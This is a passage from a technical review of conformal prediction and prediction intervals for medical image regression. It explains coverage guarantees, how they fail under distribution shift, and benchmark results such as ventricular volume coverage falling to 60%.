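which is the distance by which the interval missed. If the true value lies inside, the score is negative and gives the distance to the nearer end. An interval from 80 to 120 mL scores 6 if the true volume is 126 mL and −10 if it is 110 mL. The method sorts these scores, takes the one in place $k$, and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If the amount is 4 mL, an interval from 90 to 104 mL becomes 86 to 108 mL. If the original intervals were too cautious, the amount is negative and they shrink.

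In a simulation by Romano and colleagues where the noise varied from case to case, all the conformal methods covered about 91% of true values. Fixed-width intervals had a length of 2.91, intervals scaled by an estimate of each case's error averaged 2.86, and those from conformalized quantile regression averaged 1.99. Conformalized quantile regression also gave shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven standard datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that it typically beat a rival way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression. These tests used tables of numbers rather than images, so intervals may not shrink by the same amount for X-rays or ultrasound.

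Neither refinement changes which patients have the longest intervals, because one multiplies every width by the same factor and the other adds the same amount to each. If a model is most confident about patients whose outcomes it predicts poorly, conformal calibration won't change that.

### The rank argument

The proof is short enough to give in words. Take the errors of 100 calibration patients and one new patient, and sort all 101. If the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than the 91st smallest calibration error, which happens when it lands in one of the first 91 places. The probability is 91/101, or 90.1%. Leaving aside ties, the general statement for a miss rate of $\alpha$ is

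$$P(\text{true value inside})=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

and the excess over $1-\alpha$ is never more than $1/(n+1)$. The same argument works for the scaled errors and for the quantile scores.

This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A network that guessed volumes at random would also get 90% coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to be useful.

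The argument requires that nothing distinguish the calibration patients from the new one. If developers use the calibration images to decide when to stop training, as Laves and colleagues did before σ scaling, errors on those images will tend to be smaller than errors on fresh ones, so the new patient's error is more likely to rank near the top. Using several images from each patient is also a problem, because a thousand images from 100 patients contain much less information about the next patient than one image from each of a thousand patients.

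### What one calibration set delivers

The 90.1% is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn, and it has only one. If the 91st smallest error happens to be low, every later interval will be too short. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the coverage that results from a single calibration set, for errors without ties:

$$\text{realised coverage}\sim\text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k)$$

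With 100 calibration cases, realised coverage has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. It falls below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets and below 85% for about one in eighteen. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is 0.9 points and coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) also warn in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% with a small calibration set.

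A hospital that wants more certainty can use a larger error from the list. With 100 patients, using the 95th smallest error instead of the 91st reduces the chance of realised coverage below 90% from 45% to about 6%, but makes the intervals longer. Full conformal prediction avoids setting cases aside, but it must refit the model for every candidate value of every new patient. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu made this practical for image classification by refitting only a simple final layer. In regression, the candidate values are continuous, so an exact version would generally need infinitely many refits.

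### An average over patients

Even with a perfect calibration set, the guarantee limits only the total number of misses, which could all fall on the same side of the interval. For example, they could all be patients whose true ejection fraction is below the interval, and who might therefore need a defibrillator. Romano and colleagues offer a variant that calibrates the two ends of the interval separately, so that each has its own limit on misses.

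The misses can also fall entirely on one group of patients. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Intervals that always contain the true value in group A and never in group B have exactly 90% coverage. Marginal coverage is this average over the whole population. Conditional coverage would require 90% for every possible input, so the figure would apply to each individual patient.

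Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for continuous data unless its intervals have infinite expected length, which makes them useless. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The calibration set almost never contains a patient with exactly the same image as the new patient. Without assumptions, even patients with nearly the same image could have quite different volumes, so no finite interval can guarantee coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that later work found serious difficulties even with weaker versions of conditional coverage.

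In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested conformal prediction on photographs of seven skin conditions. In classification, the method outputs a set of possible diagnoses instead of an interval. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma.

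The most extreme figure comes from You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They predicted deaths in intensive care from tables of first-day measurements, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. With one of their models, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the errors could be concentrated among them without changing the overall figure much. A regression model need not fail as badly as this yes-or-no prediction did, but if it pulls its estimates for rare, very weak hearts towards the average, its errors will be concentrated among the patients with the lowest ejection fractions.

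A partial remedy is to calibrate separately within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands. The rank argument then holds within each group if its patients are exchangeable. But each group needs its own calibration cases, and Mehrtens and colleagues point out that there may be too few for rare diseases or combinations of attributes. Grouping by outcome is even harder because a new patient's outcome is unknown. Coverage among patients who died rose to 90.8% when You and colleagues calibrated by both predicted risk and outcome, but the prediction was "either" for 63.7% of all patients.

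Coverage can also look good for a group of patients because errors at different hospitals cancel out. You et al. calibrated separately according to whether a patient's record contained a particular measurement. When they pooled the test hospitals, separate calibration reduced the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for a logistic regression model. When they measured the deviations within each hospital and then averaged them, the improvement was only about 0.45 points, because pooling had let coverage that was too high at one hospital cancel coverage that was too low at another. For a second model, the within-hospital result was slightly worse with separate calibration than without it, though that difference could be chance.

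### How fast coverage falls when errors change

The average itself lapses once the new patients' errors stop resembling the calibration errors. Suppose a model's volume errors follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 mL. A large calibration set then gives intervals of 16.4 mL either side of the prediction. The table shows what happens if the hospital keeps these intervals while the errors change:

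| Change in the errors | Coverage of the original intervals | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 16.4 mL |
| Systematic error of 5 mL | 86% | 18.4 mL |
| Systematic error of 10 mL | 74% | 22.8 mL |
| Systematic error of 20 mL | 36% | 32.8 mL |
| Spread doubled to 20 mL | 59% | 32.9 mL |
| Systematic error of 10 mL and doubled spread | 53% | 36.8 mL |

A systematic error of half a standard deviation lowers coverage only slightly, but one of two standard deviations leaves nearly two thirds of patients outside their intervals. The last column gives the interval width that recalibrating at the new hospital would produce. A systematic error of 20 mL and a doubled spread require almost the same width, but a hospital that knew about the 20 mL error would do better to subtract it from every prediction and keep the original width.

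Coverage can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if the model makes the same errors on each kind of patient. Suppose the intervals contain the true ejection fraction for 94% of patients with normal hearts and 54% of patients with weak hearts. If nine in ten patients have normal hearts, overall coverage is 90%. At a heart-failure clinic where half the patients have weak hearts, it is 74%.

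Mehrtens and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when classifying tissue images as tumour or normal. They trained on slides from three medical centres, and coverage fell below its target on slides from two others. Coverage also fell on slides from the original centres when the researchers changed the proportion showing tumour. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new centres restored coverage there.

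### Weighting the calibration cases

Statisticians have proposed several ways to keep some guarantee when exchangeability fails. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, deal with the case where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and true value stays the same. For each image $x$, let $w(x)$ be how many times more common such images are at the new hospital than in the calibration data. Each calibration error then gets the weight

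$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

and the method goes up the sorted list until the weights add up to 90%. The new patient's own weight counts as an infinitely large error. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose portable ultrasound machines produced 100 of 1,000 calibration images but will produce half the images at the new hospital. The portable images each get a weight of 5 before normalisation and the others 0.56, so that each type contributes half the total. If errors on portable images are larger, the intervals become longer. The result is also less stable, because only 100 images now carry half the weight. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, for the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. Here it gives 360 instead of 1,000,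 and the standard deviation of realised coverage rises from 0.9 to about 1.6 percentage points.

Guarantees for one particular calibration set can weaken much more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group is about 21 times as common in the new data while everything else hardly changes. A bound based on the largest weight divides the effective size of the calibration set by about 21, so 1,000 cases would count as about 48. The paper develops sharper bounds.

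To use weighting, a hospital needs a sample of its own images but not their true values. It can train a classifier to tell its images from the calibration images and convert the classifier's probabilities into weights. The guarantee assumes that the weights are exactly right, but they may be very hard to estimate for whole images. If a new scanner gives every image a recognisable texture, the classifier will separate the two sets of images almost perfectly, and nearly all the calibration cases will get a weight close to zero. A children's hospital faces the same problem if the calibration set contains only adults, because weighting cannot supply the missing cases.

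The second assumption is also doubtful in medicine. A blurred image that could show an ejection fraction of either 35% or 50% is more likely to mean 35% at a heart-failure clinic than in a general screening programme. The relation between image and true value therefore changes with the mix of patients, and weighting by image alone will not restore the coverage. The hospital cannot check this assumption without true values for some of its own patients.

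### Bounding the loss

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, bounds how much coverage can be lost. As Lee (2026) summarises the result in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, the loss is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of errors at calibration and in use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The probability that the error is at most 16.4 mL therefore cannot fall by more than this distance.

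For the normal errors in the table, the bound is quite tight. The lower bound on coverage is 69% with a systematic error of 10 mL (actual coverage is 74%), 33% with one of 20 mL (actual 36%) and 58% with a doubled spread (actual 59%). But to calculate the distance, a hospital would need to know the distribution of the model's errors on its own patients. If it had enough true values for that, it could count how many fell inside their intervals. The bound explains why a small shift does limited harm, but it doesn't protect a hospital by itself.

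### Adjusting the intervals as results arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It checks each interval against the true value and then adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.1-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\alpha$ changes. With $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha$ by 0.009 and makes the next interval longer, while a hit raises it by 0.001 and makes the next one shorter. Nine hits balance one miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

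The method achieves this even if the model becomes worthless. Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row push $\alpha$ below zero. The target coverage then exceeds 100%, and the method gives an infinitely long interval, which cannot miss. At this speed, the number of misses cannot exceed a tenth of the patients by more than 11. Because the guarantee covers the long-run average, the method may meet it with a run of misses followed by a run of uninformative intervals.

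Lee measured this on supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with tabular data and classification models. Coverage dropped by more than 70 percentage points on three of eight tasks. Adaptive conformal inference recovered between 47.5 and 71.8 points on these three, but on the task with the largest recovery, its prediction sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. The equivalent for a heart measurement would be an interval containing values from both healthy and failing hearts. Lee judged only one of the three tasks still usable afterwards.

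The same experiments suggest that general tests for distribution shift are a poor warning of lost coverage. Standard tests detected a shift on all eight tasks, including one where coverage fell by only 0.1 points, and the size of the signal was almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. On the three worst tasks, the models became more confident as their coverage collapsed. Lee proposes an early warning based on how heavily a model depends on a single input variable, but it worked mainly for boosted decision trees and was not reliable for neural networks.

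The main obstacle to using adaptive methods in a hospital is getting true values. The true volume of a ventricle stays unknown unless someone measures it again by a better method, such as MRI. If the hospital re-measures one patient in twenty at random, the method gets only about twelve results from 240 patients, even if every interval is wrong. If doctors order the extra scan mainly when an estimate looks odd, the method will adjust its intervals to suit those unusual patients instead of the patients whose estimates nobody questioned.

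## A controlled test of ten methods on shifted image data

Coverage falls after a shift because the network's errors change, and theory cannot predict how much they will change for a given set of images. Gustafsson and colleagues measured the fall with a benchmark for comparing methods on eight image datasets. In most of these datasets, the test images differ from the training images in a known way.

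Earlier benchmarks of uncertainty under shift mostly dealt with classification. The closest to this one was *Shifts*, which Andrey Malinin and colleagues released in 2021. Its tasks were weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion prediction, so it had no medical images. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, it also tested only ensembles and did not measure their calibration.

### Eight datasets and their shifts

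Every image is 64 × 64 pixels and comes with one number to predict. The last column gives the number of training, validation and test images.

| Dataset | Number to predict | Training and validation images | Test images | Image counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Cells in an artificial microscope image | Part of the range of cell counts | 1 to 200 cells | 10,000 / 2,000 / 10,000 |
| Chair angle | Angle of a computer-drawn chair | Part of the range of angles | 0° to 90° | 11,760 / 2,940 / 11,225 |
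| Asset wealth | Wealth index of an area, from a satellite image | One group of African countries | Other African countries | 9,797 / 1,000 / 3,963 |
| Ventricular volume | Volume of the left ventricle, from an ultrasound image | Contracted hearts | Filled hearts | 7,460 / 1,288 / 1,276 |
| Brain tumour | Tumour pixels in a slice of an MRI scan | Randomly chosen scans | Other randomly chosen scans | 20,614 / 6,116 / 6,252 |
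| Skin lesion | Lesion pixels in a magnified photograph of skin | Austria | Australia | 6,592 / 1,164 / 2,259 |
| Histology | Pixels showing cell nuclei in stained tissue | Two collections | A third collection, from a different institution | 10,808 / 2,702 / 2,267 |
| Aerial buildings | Building pixels in an aerial photograph | Austin and Chicago | West Tyrol, Austria | 11,184 / 2,797 / 3,890 |

The cell and chair images are synthetic, so the researchers could control the shift exactly. They made two shifted versions of each dataset. In the "tails" version, the training images cover only the middle of the range, 51 to 150 cells or chair angles of 15° to 75°. In the "gap" version, the training images leave out the middle and show fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells, or angles below 30° or above 60°. The test images always cover the full range. An unshifted version of each dataset serves as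 a control, which brings the total to twelve datasets.

### One network and ten methods

All ten methods use ResNet34, a common 34-layer image network. It turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, called features, and a small final part computes the prediction from them. Training always ran for 75 passes through the data, with the same settings for all datasets.

Five of the methods give an interval for every image: conformal prediction with intervals of one fixed length, a Gaussian model, an ensemble of five Gaussian models, quantile regression, and a plain ensemble of five networks trained on squared error. The plain ensemble sets the interval length only from how much its networks disagree.

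The other five add selective prediction to the Gaussian model or the Gaussian ensemble, so that the model abstains on some images.

Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues widened or narrowed every method's intervals until exactly 90% of the true values in the validation set lay inside. They moved both ends by the same amount, as in conformalized quantile regression. This adjustment removed the overconfidence from overfitting that Laves and colleagues found. It also gave every method a conformal guarantee for images exchangeable with the validation images. If coverage then falls well below 90% on a large test set, the likely cause is a difference between the validation and test images.

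The researchers trained 20 networks for each method and dataset and averaged the results of five chosen at random. They formed each ensemble by drawing five of the 20, and repeated the draw five times.

### Coverage on the real images

On the two unshifted controls, all five methods covered 90% or 91% of the test values. The next table gives their coverage on the six real-world datasets, where the target was also 90%. The averages in the last column are calculated from the paper's results.

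| Method | Asset wealth | Ventricular volume | Brain tumour | Skin lesion | Histology | Aerial buildings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 87% | 60% | 89% | 71% | 84% | 64% | 76% |
| Ensemble | 87% | 71% | 88% | 74% | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| Gaussian | 84% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 59% | 70% | 76% |
| Gaussian ensemble | 87% | 80% | 87% | 82% | 55% | 81% | 79% |
| Quantile regression | 82% | 71% | 88% | 72% | 68% | 76% | 76% |

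None of the thirty results reaches 90% coverage. The shortfall is small for asset wealth and brain tumours, but elsewhere it is usually 10 points or more. Conformal prediction did worst on ventricular volume, where its intervals missed 40% of the true values instead of the intended 10%. With 1,276 test images, chance would change that result by only a point or two.

Because the conformal intervals all have the same length, their coverage also shows how the errors themselves changed. Gustafsson and colleagues repeated the test with 80% and 95% intervals, which gives three points for comparison:

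| Distance from the prediction | Larger errors on contracted hearts (validation) | Larger errors on filled hearts (test) |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 mL | 20% | 54% |
| 23.7 mL | 10% | 40% |
| 35.1 mL | 5% | 22% |

A 90% interval for filled hearts would therefore have to extend well beyond 35 mL either side of the prediction, whereas 23.7 mL was enough for contracted hearts. Using a higher stated probability does not solve the problem, since the 95% intervals in the table missed about four and a half times as often as they should, a worse ratio than for the 80% intervals.

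The Gaussian ensemble did much better on these hearts, with 80% coverage, even though its intervals were shorter on the validation images. They averaged 40.0 mL there, against 47.5 mL for conformal prediction. The ensemble's intervals can lengthen when an image is unusual, and its predictions on the validation images were also slightly more accurate. The paper doesn't show how much each advantage contributed, because it gives interval lengths only for the validation images.

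The order reversed on the histology images, where the Gaussian ensemble's coverage fell to 55% while conformal prediction's was still 84%. Longer intervals on the validation images again did not prevent a loss of coverage, since the Gaussian ensemble's averaged 1,109 pixels and the conformal ones 994, both about a quarter of the image. Gustafsson and colleagues say it is unclear why methods whose intervals vary in length did badly on this dataset.

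The plain ensemble's intervals also vary in length, yet it covered 81%, possibly because the predictions of five networks trained on the same images differ from each other by much less than they differ from the true values. Most of the interval would then come from the calibration step, which adds the same amount for every image, and the ensemble would behave much like conformal prediction. The methods that did badly were the ones whose networks had learned a variance or quantiles from the training data.

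The two ensembles had the best average coverage in this table, and Gustafsson and colleagues also found them the best overall in accuracy and interval length, so a developer would probably choose one of them. But the Gaussian ensemble's coverage ranged from 55% to 87% across individual datasets, so its 79% average is a poor guide to its coverage at a new hospital.

Coverage can also change when the same model is retrained. For quantile regression on the aerial photographs, the spread in coverage across the five networks was about 9 percentage points, although each had been calibrated to exactly 90% on the validation images. A hospital receives one trained network rather than the average of five, and it cannot tell from the validation images whether that network is one of the better ones.

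### What the synthetic shifts do to coverage

On the "tails" version of the cell images, coverage fell to between 50% and 59%. A simple calculation shows what this means for images outside the training range. Let $s$ be the share of test images inside the range and $c$ the coverage of those outside it. If coverage inside the range is still 90%, then

$$\text{Coverage}=0.9\,s+c\,(1-s)$$

With test targets spread evenly from 1 to 200 cells, half lie inside the training range, so those images alone contribute 45 points. The other half contribute only 5 to 14 points. In other words, the intervals missed between 73% and 90% of the images outside the range. The same calculation for all four shifted versions gives:

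| Dataset | Test images inside the training range | Coverage over the five methods | Implied coverage outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 50% | 50% to 59% | 10% to 27% |
| Cells, gap | 50% | 64% to 71% | 38% to 51% |
| Chair angle, tails | 67% | 61% to 66% | 4% to 18% |
| Chair angle, gap | 67% | 66% to 75% | 18% to 45% |

The even spread and the 90% coverage inside the range are both assumptions. Small departures from either would change the last column by a few points but not the overall pattern.

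Coverage was higher when the training data had a gap in the middle than when they lacked the tails. In the gap version, an image with 100 cells lies between training images with fewer than 50 cells and those with more than 150, whereas in the tails version an image with 200 cells lies beyond all the training images. This suggests that a medical imaging model may handle a missing middle range of values better than a missing extreme, although these datasets are too artificial to establish that.

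A miss can be a small error. On the tails version of the chair images, four of the methods had intervals that averaged only about 1° long on the validation set. A prediction that was off by 1° would usually count as a miss, even though it would be excellent for most purposes. Quantile regression had intervals about 3° long and the highest coverage.

Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the range of targets in the cell test images in steps, and coverage fell each time. If the targets are evenly spread, the share of images outside the training range rises from zero to 21%, 34%, 43% and 50%. Part of the gradual decline therefore comes from the changing mix of images, and a benchmark's overall coverage depends on how many difficult cases its designers included.

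### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

Selective prediction could in principle deal with such a mix by giving intervals only for familiar images. The model calculates a score for each image and abstains if the score is above a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would predict on 95% of the validation images. On the test images, they measured the prediction rate, which is the share of images the model predicted on, and the coverage on those images alone.

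Their main score is feature-space density, which measures how close an image's 512 features lie to those of the training images. They fitted a sum of four multidimensional normal distributions to the training features:

$$p(g)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(g;\,m_k,\,S_k)$$

Here $g$ is the list of features for an image. Each of the four distributions has a centre $m_k$, a covariance $S_k$ that describes its shape, and a weight $\pi_k$. An image far from all four centres has low density, so the model abstains. The calculation does not use the true value, so a hospital could run it on every new image.

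A nearest-neighbour score serves the same purpose without fitting any distributions. It is the average distance from the image's features to those of the ten most similar training images. As a baseline for both scores, the researchers used the variance that the Gaussian model already predicts.

The table shows the Gaussian model's coverage with and without each score. The prediction rate is in brackets.

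| Dataset | All images | Feature-space density | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54% | 89% (54%) | 86% (57%) | 69% (69%) |
| Cells, gap | 66% | 89% (49%) | 87% (54%) | 65% (97%) |
| Chair angle, tails | 62% | 90% (66%) | 86% (70%) | 65% (92%) |
| Chair angle, gap | 69% | 91% (65%) | 91% (67%) | 69% (98%) |
| Asset wealth | 84% | 85% (94%) | 85% (93%) | 85% (93%) |
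| Ventricular volume | 73% | 75% (71%) | 74% (91%) | 75% (69%) |
| Brain tumour | 87% | 88% (97%) | 89% (95%) | 88% (98%) |
| Skin lesion | 80% | 82% (85%) | 81% (93%) | 80% (78%) |
| Histology | 59% | 60% (91%) | 61% (85%) | 59% (over 99%) |
| Aerial buildings | 70% | 77% (65%) | 65% (84%) | 73% (71%) |

Feature-space density worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images. In the tails version of the cell images, coverage rose from 54% to 89% while the model made predictions for 54% of the images, close to the half that lie inside the training range. For the chair images, the prediction rates were close to the corresponding share of two thirds. The model therefore abstained on roughly the right number of images, which also supports the assumption that the targets are evenly spread.

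On the real images, the same score hardly helped. For ventricular volume, the model abstained on 29% of the hearts, and coverage rose from 73% to 75%. Without abstention, the intervals would miss the true volume for about 269 of 1,000 such patients. Abstaining on 292 patients would remove about 94 of these misses, compared with about 79 if the 292 were chosen at random. Among the remaining 708 patients, about 175 intervals would still miss the true volume.

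Abstaining can even lower coverage. With the nearest-neighbour score, coverage on the aerial photographs fell from 70% to 65%. By a rough calculation from the averages, the intervals for the rejected photographs contained the true value about 95% of the time, so abstaining removed some of the model's most reliable intervals.

Similarly, the Gaussian ensemble's coverage on ventricular volume fell from 80% to 76% when it abstained on the 31% of hearts about which its networks disagreed most. Disagreement makes an interval longer, and longer intervals are more likely to contain the true value. Rejecting these hearts therefore leaves the shorter intervals, which are most likely to mislead a user. The rejected hearts may still have had larger errors, but the paper doesn't report errors separately for accepted and rejected images.

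### Coverage against the prediction rate

Across all twelve datasets, the Gaussian ensemble with feature-space density came closest to 90% coverage on average, but it made the fewest predictions. Among the five selective methods, the better a method's average coverage, the lower its prediction rate, and Gustafsson and colleagues suggest this trade-off may be inherent.

The results for individual datasets are less regular. On the aerial photographs, the Gaussian ensemble with feature-space density as its uncertainty score made predictions for 69% of images, and its prediction intervals contained the true value for 85% of those. With disagreement between ensemble members as the score instead, it made predictions for only 57%, with 84% coverage. A better score can therefore improve both figures, although a model must still withhold some predictions to avoid intervals that miss the true value.

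Gustafsson and colleagues think many medical applications would tolerate very low prediction rates if the remaining intervals were calibrated. That depends on whether someone has time to measure the rejected cases. On the ventricular data, however, the remaining intervals were not calibrated, so a hospital would take on this extra work and still be unable to rely on them.

### Why feature-space density failed on the real images

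Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the features of real images have a more complicated distribution than four normal distributions can describe. If so, a better model of the features might close it. They tried two and eight distributions instead of four, five and 20 neighbours instead of ten, another measure of distance, and a constraint on the network meant to keep its features well spread. None of these changes consistently improved the results. This suggests that simple tuning won't solve the problem, though a different kind of density model might.

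How the datasets were built may matter just as much. In the synthetic data, at least half the test images resemble the training images, so a good score only has to separate them from the rest. All the ventricular test images show filled hearts, so there may be no large group of familiar hearts on which the intervals are still calibrated. Rejecting every filled heart as unfamiliar would leave almost no predictions, while accepting most of them would keep the errors.

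The density score seems to have failed on the histology images for a different reason. It accepted 91% of the test images, close to the 95% of validation images it was set to accept, even though the Gaussian model's intervals missed 41% of the true values. The features of images from the new institution must have been fairly typical by this measure. This could be the feature collapse that Postels and colleagues describe.

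The predicted variance was even less useful as a warning on these images. By design, 5% of the validation images had a variance above the threshold, but only about 0.1% of the test images did, so the Gaussian model was, if anything, more confident about the unfamiliar tissue. This would help explain why its coverage fell so far while that of the fixed conformal intervals held up. The tissue might also have contained fewer nuclei, which could have led the network to predict low variances, and the reported results are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

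Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *PAGER*, argue that no single score of this kind is enough, because a network can be confident but wrong about an image near its training data, or uncertain but right about one further away. They combine two scores from a network that learns to predict each case relative to a reference case. The uncertainty score measures how much the prediction changes with the choice of reference. The other score uses the new case as the reference and measures how accurately the network recovers the known values of training cases. If the error is large, the new case probably doesn't fit the pattern of the training data.

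They tested this on four artificial curves and measured what share of the cases rated as safe were among the fifth with the largest errors. That share was 5% to 14% with uncertainty alone, 2% to 14% with the second score alone, and 0% to 12% with both. The improvement is modest on some curves, and these are much simpler problems than reading an ultrasound image. PAGER also ranks cases within the test set and counts the lowest quarter on each score as low, so it could rate some cases as safe even if the whole set came from an unfamiliar scanner. The ratings also do not make the intervals more accurate.

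### How far the results apply to hospitals

The ventricular test is the most extreme of the medical tests and the least like ordinary practice. A developer who wanted to measure filled hearts would train on filled hearts, and the ultrasound data contain both stages for every patient. The 60% coverage therefore does not estimate what a real heart program would achieve at a new hospital. But the test shows what can happen when the values in use are larger than those in training, as they might be at a clinic for patients with enlarged hearts.

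A filled heart is larger and also looks different, so this test changes both the true values and the appearance of the images. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that developers can easily overlook changes in the distribution of the true values. The benchmark can't show which change did more harm here.

The brain tumour data have the opposite problem, since Gustafsson and colleagues divided the scans at random, without a deliberate shift. The coverage of 87% to 89% is therefore little evidence of how the methods would perform at another hospital. It may not show overconfidence either, because the 6,252 test images are slices of roughly a hundred scans, and slices of one tumour tend to have similar errors. A few difficult tumours in the test set could lower coverage by several points for all five methods at once.

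The skin and histology data are closer to a real move between sites because the test images come from another country or institution. Coverage there ranged from 55% to 84%. But each dataset has only one test site, and the reported spread comes from retraining the networks, so it does not measure how much coverage would vary between, say, ten Australian clinics.

The aerial photographs are the only dataset with alternative test sites. Gustafsson and colleagues replaced rural Tyrol with Vienna, a city, and with Kitsap County in Washington State, which is in the same country as the training images. They thought the shift might be smaller at both sites, but found no clear trend in coverage. A hospital should therefore be cautious about assuming that a model will work because its setting seems similar to the training setting.

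The change in prediction error was a better guide. On most of the twelve datasets, coverage fell further the more the average error grew from validation to test images, with histology again the exception. However, a hospital can calculate the change in error only if it has true values for its own patients.

Another limitation is that all the results come from ResNet34 and small images. The skin photographs were shrunk from 600 by 450 pixels to 64 by 64, which discards most of the detail. Larger networks with sharper images would probably make smaller errors, but their intervals might not be more reliable after a shift, a question Gustafsson and colleagues leave to future work. Still, the average error for the heart predictions was 10 to 13 mL on the validation images, similar to the 13.3 mL that Ghorbani and colleagues reported for contracted hearts with EchoNet, though on different patients.

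A model that reaches 90% coverage on its developer's held-out images may not reach 90% on a hospital's images. This holds for all ten methods, including those with a theoretical guarantee. The benchmark doesn't show how much coverage a particular product would lose at a new site, or that every new site would see a loss. Finding out requires comparing the model's intervals with true values from that site.

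### Later work on the same question

Similar failures occur well outside medical imaging. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven tabular engineering datasets, comparing an ordinary random split with a mild shift and a severe one. The severe shifts included concrete older than any in the training data, a type of engine fault missing from that data, and an air-quality sensor that stayed in use from autumn into winter.

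Each interval had a stated 95% probability of containing the true value. On the random split, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under the severe shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference in how these methods ranked, though seven datasets are too few to detect a small one. Coverage fell most where the prediction error grew most, as it generally did on the image data.

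Ensembles ranked their errors correctly, but their uncertainty estimates were too small. Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between cases, sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the target. Developers usually tune a model's settings on their own data. Improvements from this tuning carried over to the mild shift but had almost no relation to performance under the severe shift, with a rank correlation of 0.04.

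The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, abstained on 85% of the cases under the severe shifts. Using exact instead of estimated weights did not reduce the abstentions, because there were too few relevant calibration cases. Coverage stayed close to the target for most of the predictions it gave, but was only 67% for the few it gave on concrete. The method still failed more cautiously than the ventricular models, which gave predictions for about 70% of the hearts and missed a quarter of them.

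*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) used the benchmark's ventricular data to study a different problem, in which the user has a few labelled images from the new setting and can calibrate on them. Calibrating on these images restores the coverage guarantee, so the paper compared only the lengths of the intervals. Its method estimates the model's average error in the new setting and, if that error is clearly different from zero, shifts the intervals to correct for it.

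They also tested the method on photographs of faces, using a model trained on ages 18 to 50 to predict ages above 50. With 50 labelled photographs from the older group, standard conformal intervals had an average length of 7.7 on the paper's scale. Correcting for the average error reduced this to 2.5. Without a shift, the correction did not change the length, which was 3.1. A model trained on contracted hearts may well underestimate most filled ones, and in that case a small number of local measurements could correct much of the error and restore the coverage.

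## Tests at other hospitals and in other countries

Researchers test whether prediction intervals hold at another hospital or in another country by fixing the model and its interval widths at the original site, then counting how often the true value falls outside the intervals at the new one. Published tests of medical regression models that report the intervals' stated probability, their coverage at the new site and their length are hard to find. More often, a study reports how much the average error grew, or checks the intervals only on held-out patients from the original source. The most complete external tests are of models that grade disease.

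### Gestational age in a second study

Ultrasound estimates gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has advanced, most accurately in the first three months, but many women first see a doctor later. Lee, Bradburn and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for accurate estimation of fetal gestational age*, trained a network to estimate gestational age from later scans of 3,809 women in an international study. They tested the network on 424 other women from that study and on 2,304 women at the six sites of a second study. The true ages came from dating done early in pregnancy.

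The paper gives no intervals for individual patients, but it does count the estimates that fell within seven days of the true age. One can treat this as an interval with a fixed length of 14 days:

| Stage of pregnancy | Within 7 days, same study | Within 7 days, second study | Average error, same study | Average error, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7% | 85.1% | 3.5 days | 4.1 days |
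| Weeks 18 to 27 | 94.5% | 88.1% | 3.0 days | 3.7 days |
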